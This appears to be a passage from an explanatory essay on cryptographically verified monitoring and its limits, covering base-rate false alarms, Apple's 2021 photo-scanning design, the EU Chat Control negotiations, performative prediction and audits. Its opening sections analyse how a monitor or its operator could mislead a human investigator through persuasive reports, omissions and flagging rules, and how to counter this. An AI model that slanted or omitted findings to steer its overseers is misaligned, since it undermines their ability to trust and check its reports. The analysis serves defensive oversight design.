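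A short report therefore has roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation, but an AI may lose its advantage over human writers. The slowed-down AI made 12 claims in about 350 words per conversation. At that density, 200 words would contain about seven claims, and a skilled human analyst with enough time could include as many.

A shift of 7 points matters only near the investigator's threshold. Moving an estimate from 45 to 52 per cent could lead the investigator to open a case, while moving it from 20 to 27 per cent would change nothing. In the 2026 experiments, the effects of conversations fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of 10 months. This decline would hardly protect an account holder, because an investigator usually decides soon after reading the output.

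Other differences could make the effect larger or smaller. The participants were members of the public giving opinions on politics, whereas an investigator is trained and may be able to check the messages. But the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew little about the issue, and an investigator usually knows nothing about the account holder beyond the report. None of these experiments tested investigators reading reports about individuals, so 7 points is a rough guide at best.

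### Fixed wording, error rates and second reports

Fixed wording, with one approved sentence for each finding, removes the monitor's control over tone. Reviewers can also test a few dozen approved sentences on readers in advance, which they couldn't do with free prose. Requiring the list of findings to include any evidence against a threat would also address omissions, to the extent that the monitor reports its findings faithfully. But fixed wording doesn't affect the rule that decides which accounts to flag, and the worked case needs no wording beyond a flag.

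Disclosing the monitor's error rates helps an investigator who overestimates its accuracy. If the operator had to disclose that the monitor flags three in seven harmless accounts, an investigator with a threshold of 75 per cent would stop acting on its flags. The operator could prove the rate in zero knowledge on a sealed set of test accounts, since the protocol of Canetti and colleagues can certify any property of a hidden rule. Someone other than the operator should choose the property and the test accounts, because the operator could choose ones that make the monitor look good.

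The rate also has to match the population the monitor is used on. Among the referred accounts, half of the flagged holders are dangerous. If the chat service used the same monitor on all of its accounts, where 100 in a million holders are dangerous, only about one in 4,300 flagged holders would be dangerous.

In the original worked case, however, the investigator already knows the error rate and opens 600 cases anyway. A stated rate would protect harmless people there only if the investigator also had to meet a stricter standard. Suppose a binding policy forbids opening a case unless the account is at least 80 per cent likely to be dangerous. The operator's best rule is then to flag all 300 dangerous accounts and 75 harmless ones, since 300 out of 375 is 80 per cent. The investigator then opens cases on 75 harmless people instead of 300, and still catches everyone who is dangerous. The policy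 has to be firm, because if the investigator acted on a flag at 50 per cent, the operator would go back to the old rule.

A second monitor from a different designer can help even more. Suppose it flags every dangerous account and one in ten harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's. If the investigator opens only cases that both monitors flag, the 600 cases shrink to 330, of which 30 concern harmless people. Even if the first operator responded by flagging everybody, the total would rise only to 370. Secure computation makes it easier to add a second monitor, because the monitor can process the same sealed records without its designer seeing them.

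The result depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both use the same underlying model, they may flag the same harmless people, and the investigator would open as many as 600 cases with more confidence than before. A colleague who reads only the first monitor's report is not an independent check either, because they cannot see what the monitor omitted. With two written reports, the investigator may also side with the one that makes more claims, so both should have the same length limit.

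## What happens when outputs are acted on

Suppose the chat service has an honest operator, a well-tested monitor and a valid proof for every alert. Of its million account holders, 100 are planning violence. The monitor flags 99 per cent of them and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It raises 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so an investigator who opens a flagged account finds someone planning violence about one time in eleven.

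### Why most alerts are wrong

The cause is the low *base rate*, the share of users who are dangerous. The service has almost 10,000 harmless users for every dangerous one, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than there are dangerous users. The proofs cannot distinguish true alerts from false ones, because the approved model produced all 1,099.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
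| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 30,000 | 0.3 per cent |

For some kinds of monitoring, the last row may be the most realistic. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports on a December 2026 open letter in which more than 600 scientists told European lawmakers that nobody can currently build a detector for grooming or previously unknown abuse images with an error rate below "a few percent". The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats such images, has dismissed similar criticisms as misconceptions about how detection works.

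The operator could wait for a second alert before anyone opens a user's account. If the monitor's mistakes were random, only about one harmless user in a million would get two alerts in a row, while 98 of the 100 dangerous users would. But a novelist who writes violent scenes every week is likely to trigger the same mistake each time.

### How officials use scores

Reading 1,099 accounts at half an hour each takes about 14 working weeks. The outcome depends on how well the investigator separates true alerts from false ones. If they act on 90 per cent of the true alerts and 5 per cent of the false ones, they act against 89 dangerous people and 50 harmless ones. If they act on every alert, they act against about 1,000 harmless people.

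Studies of officials who work with risk scores have had mixed results. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied call screeners at an American child-welfare agency while a technical fault made some scores wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The other 10 per cent were more accurate than the algorithm and seemed to make better use of information it lacked. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a randomised trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), found that giving a judge an algorithm's recommendations did not make bail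 decisions more accurate.

None of these officials was reading private messages, so the figures may not apply here. But they suggest that human review helps most when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. The chat service's investigator usually has only the contents of the account, which the monitor has already processed.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos people upload to iCloud. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes how the system would compare *perceptual hashes*, short fingerprints that stay the same when someone crops or resizes a picture.

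| Step | Safeguard | Does cryptography enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child-safety organisations turn known abuse images into hashes | Apple uses a hash only if organisations under two different governments supplied it | Partly: an auditor can check how Apple combined the lists, but not the images behind them |
| The phone compares each photo with the hashes and attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" | The phone cannot tell whether the photo matched | Yes |
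| Apple's servers open the vouchers of matching photos | They can do so only after the account passes a threshold, initially 30 matches | Yes |
| A reviewer looks at small copies of the matching photos | The reviewer rejects anything that is not abuse | No |
| Apple disables the account and reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with the police | Company policy and law | No |

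The comparison uses *private set intersection*, a form of secure computation that finds the entries two lists have in common and hides the rest. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* adds that *threshold secret sharing* keeps the matching vouchers unreadable until there are enough of them.

Suppose an account's key is 42 and two matches should be enough to recover it. The phone picks a random slope, such as 70, and calculates points on the line 42 + 70x, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. At x = 1 the value is 11, and at x = 2 it is 81. Each voucher contains one such point, and Apple can read only the points from matching photos. Two points give the slope, 81 − 11 = 70, and subtracting 70 from 11 gives −59, which has the remainder 42. A single point gives no information about the key, because every possible key fits it with some slope. A curve with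 more terms can require 30 points instead of two. The cryptographer Benny Pinkas, who assessed the design for Apple, describes the combination as two layers of encryption (Pinkas, in *Technical Assessment of CSAM Detection*).

The threshold of 30 matches also addresses the base-rate problem. Apple compared 100 million innocent photos with the hashes and found three false matches, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photos has almost a one in ten chance of at least one false match. The chance of 30 is far below one in a trillion if the errors are unrelated. Unrelated errors are more plausible for accidental photo matches than for a monitor's repeated classifications of one novelist's writing.

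### What the critics objected to

Few critics questioned the proofs. *Analyzing Cryptography in Context* (Canetti, Ha and Kaptchuk) reports that critics objected to the design because it put too much trust in Apple's operators and gave users no way to detect abuse. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argues that once phones contain a scanner, governments will press companies to search for other kinds of content.

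Changing the list of hashes would be enough to make the system flag other images. Apple concedes in its review that it cannot inspect how child-safety organisations make their hashes, and it assumes that other images might get in by mistake or through coercion. Apple's answer was that two governments would have to be involved, and that a reviewer would notice if 30 matching photos showed a protest. This is a safeguard against a corrupt child-safety organisation, but a weaker one against a government that can also pressure Apple.

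*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) shows that cryptography can reduce the need for trust. In its protocols, outside groups certify that they approve the hash list, and the operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it. Users also eventually receive notice of any false match. A newspaper could therefore ask for proof that its best-known protest photograph is not on the list. But it would have to know which photograph to ask about, and the proof would not cover how a reviewer treats a match.

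Canetti and colleagues also found a leak that had gone unnoticed in years of public debate. It would arise if Apple stored the scanned photos under *convergent encryption*, which turns identical files into identical ciphertexts. Anyone who knew the ciphertext of one abuse image could then find every account that stored the same file, including accounts far below the threshold. The proof for the matching protocol would still hold, because it did not cover how Apple stored the photos.

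Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, the company made much the same argument its critics had made two years earlier. It said that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new openings for data thieves, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

Apple kept another feature from the same announcement. It warns children on their own phones before they view or send a sexually explicit image. In the 2021 design, the parents of a child under 13 could receive a notice if the child went ahead, but Apple received no information. A false alarm would lead at worst to a needless warning and a conversation at home. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, wondered whether this feature would satisfy European lawmakers or whether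 Apple would have to scan more aggressively.

### The European proposal in late 2026

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to scan private messages, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts how support for the proposal weakened. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in November 2023. In October 2025, Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed removing compulsory scanning orders altogether.

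At the beginning of December 2026, the EU still had no permanent law on message scanning. A temporary regulation allows companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028. The CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council accepted the regulation's exclusion of encrypted messages but said this did not settle its position on the permanent law. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently scan messages, according to *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on the German news site Netzpolitik.

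Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Then a document that leaked on 1 December indicated that Ireland, the Council's new chair, wanted the rules on voluntary scanning to no longer explicitly exclude encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. Negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December, but Netzpolitik considered this far from certain.

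The main dispute is about whom to search. The Council and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning of all users permanent. The Parliament insists on limiting searches to individual suspects and known material, with a judge's approval, as Netzpolitik explains in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The Internet Watch Foundation told TechRadar that limiting detection to suspects would be a mistake, given the scale of the problem.

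Base rates help explain both positions. Suppose a judge approved searches of 1,000 of the chat service's users, including all 100 dangerous people. The same monitor would raise 99 true alerts and about one false one. But if the list included only 20 of the dangerous people, the monitor could not find the other 80. Cryptography cannot settle this dispute, because a protocol can implement either rule equally well.

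### When acting on a prediction changes the data

An investigator's actions also affect the records that the operator later uses to test or retrain the monitor. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people act on that model's predictions. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a record z. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

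θ* ∈ argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θ*)} [ℓ(z; θ)].

When people are using θ*, no other model fits the resulting data better than θ* does, so its operator would see no reason to retrain it.

Suppose 30 per cent of a city's restaurants would break hygiene rules if nobody inspected them. The city inspects more when it predicts more violations, and each percentage point in the prediction lowers the true violation rate by half a point. A prediction of θ per cent therefore leads to a true rate of 30 − 0.5θ per cent. The city uses each year's true rate as its prediction for the next year.

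| Year | Predicted violations | Actual violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 2 | 15 per cent | 22.5 per cent |
| 3 | 22.5 per cent | 18.75 per cent |
| 4 | 18.75 per cent | 20.6 per cent |

The predictions settle at 20 per cent, since 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. The model then looks perfectly accurate, but its accuracy depends on the inspections. If the city stopped them because 20 per cent seemed acceptable, the rate would return to 30 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions and the loss function meets certain conditions. If each predicted percentage point lowered the rate by 1.2 points instead of 0.5, the predictions would alternate between 30 per cent and zero.

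A stable model can also preserve an old mistake. Suppose one in five restaurants breaks the rules in each of a city's two districts, but district A gets 60 of the city's 100 inspections because officials have always distrusted it. Inspectors then find 12 violations in A and 8 in B. A model that learns from these counts sends 60 per cent of next year's inspections to A, which leads to the same split in violations. Any other initial split would persist in the same way.

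The chat service could run into both problems. If police visits stop 90 of the 99 dangerous people the monitor found, the company will record nine attacks among 1,099 alerts, and the monitor will look much worse than it is. The company also learns little about the people the monitor misses, because investigators open only flagged accounts. It could open 10,000 accounts at random, but on average it would find one dangerous person and invade the privacy of 9,999 others. A proof that the company had trained the monitor correctly on its records would still be valid despite these flaws in the records.

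### Putting the action inside the computation

A designer could include the action in the protected computation, and the protocol would then guarantee the action too. Apple's threshold did this for one action, opening a voucher, which the servers could not do until the account had enough matches.

The chat service could protect its users' identities by splitting a key among the company, a court and a privacy organisation. The system would release the name behind account 417,203 only with proof that the approved monitor had raised an alert and the agreement of two of the three key-holders. Without both, an investigator would not have the name to act on.

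The approach works for any action a computer can take by itself, such as suspending an account or blocking a payment. The output boundary then moves from the alert to its effect. Because no person reads the output, no one can misread a score or be misled by a persuasive report.

Some information still gets out, because the user and their friends can see that the account is gone. Automatic suspension would also suspend about 1,000 harmless people without anyone checking. Key-holders could provide a check, but if they see only the alert, they can't tell whether it is one of the ten in eleven that are wrong. If they read the messages, they become recipients, and the output boundary moves back to where it was.

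The cryptographic guarantee ends when a person has to act on an output. Once the key-holders release the name, the investigator can call the police, the user's employer or a journalist. The copy problem also applies to the name, as to any other output. The system could demand a signed statement from the police before releasing anything more, but the statement, like a signed oracle answer, would be only as reliable as its signer.

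Canetti and colleagues offer a way to describe this limit. They divide a system into an ideal functionality that the cryptography enforces, software that is supposed to use the functionality in a certain way, and a social part. The social part contains decisions for which nobody can specify the correct behaviour, such as whether violent messages are a threat or part of a novel. That decision cannot be moved into the functionality because no automatic test can settle it.

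The functionality itself can also serve a bad purpose. Trask and colleagues warn that a malevolent actor could train an algorithm on people's online activity under encryption, add differential privacy, and still use the results to manipulate them. For example, the chat service could compute which users are lonely and automatically show them gambling advertisements late at night. No employee would learn who they were, and the encryption would work as intended. Trask and colleagues therefore think the designers of any ideal flow of information should have to answer "ideal for whom?"

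### Purpose limits, logs and audits

Laws can restrict purposes in a way that protocols cannot. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) temporarily permits voluntary scanning, but only for detecting, reporting and removing child sexual abuse. Companies may use tools that detect suspicious patterns in text, but not tools that can work out what a conversation is about. The law requires a person to confirm any report of grooming or of a previously unknown image, but not of a known image. Companies must delete the data within 12 months, and users can complain or go to court.

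These rules apply to the investigator's phone call as well as to the software. But a purpose limit does not make misuse impossible, and it works only if someone discovers the breach. It also depends on continued political agreement. The previous version of the law expired on 3 April 2026 because the institutions could not agree on an extension, and the new one came more than three months later. Companies must report each year how many false positives they had, but the first public reports under the new law are not due until early 2027.

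Logs make breaches easier to find. For grant applications, Bicakci proposes a signed record that links the original document, the version the model received, the model and scoring rules, the time and the output. A human panel makes the decision, and an appeals board can later check what the panel was given. The chat service could add the investigator's decision and reasons to such a record. An auditor could then spot an investigator who confirms every alert within seconds, but not one who makes an unrecorded call to a journalist.

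The evidence on outside oversight is discouraging, but there isn't much of it. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, lists failures in democratic countries. In Britain and France, oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data that governments had collected in bulk. Legislators learned of secret risk scores, such as those from the Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI and the American traveller-screening programme Quiet Skies, only after leaks. Courts reviewed live facial recognition at protests months after the police had used it.

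The list is part of an argument for more technical safeguards and includes only failures, so it cannot show how often oversight works. Even SyRI was only a partial failure of oversight, because a Dutch court stopped it in 2020, after the government had used it for years.

Cryptography could help with the British and French problem because it lets an auditor test sealed data without reading them. Barez and colleagues propose public logs with a zero-knowledge proof for every output, which journalists and campaign groups could check. They describe the existing tools for this as brittle. Better tools would weaken the excuse that data are too secret to audit, but a law would still have to give the auditor the right to choose the tests and publish the results.
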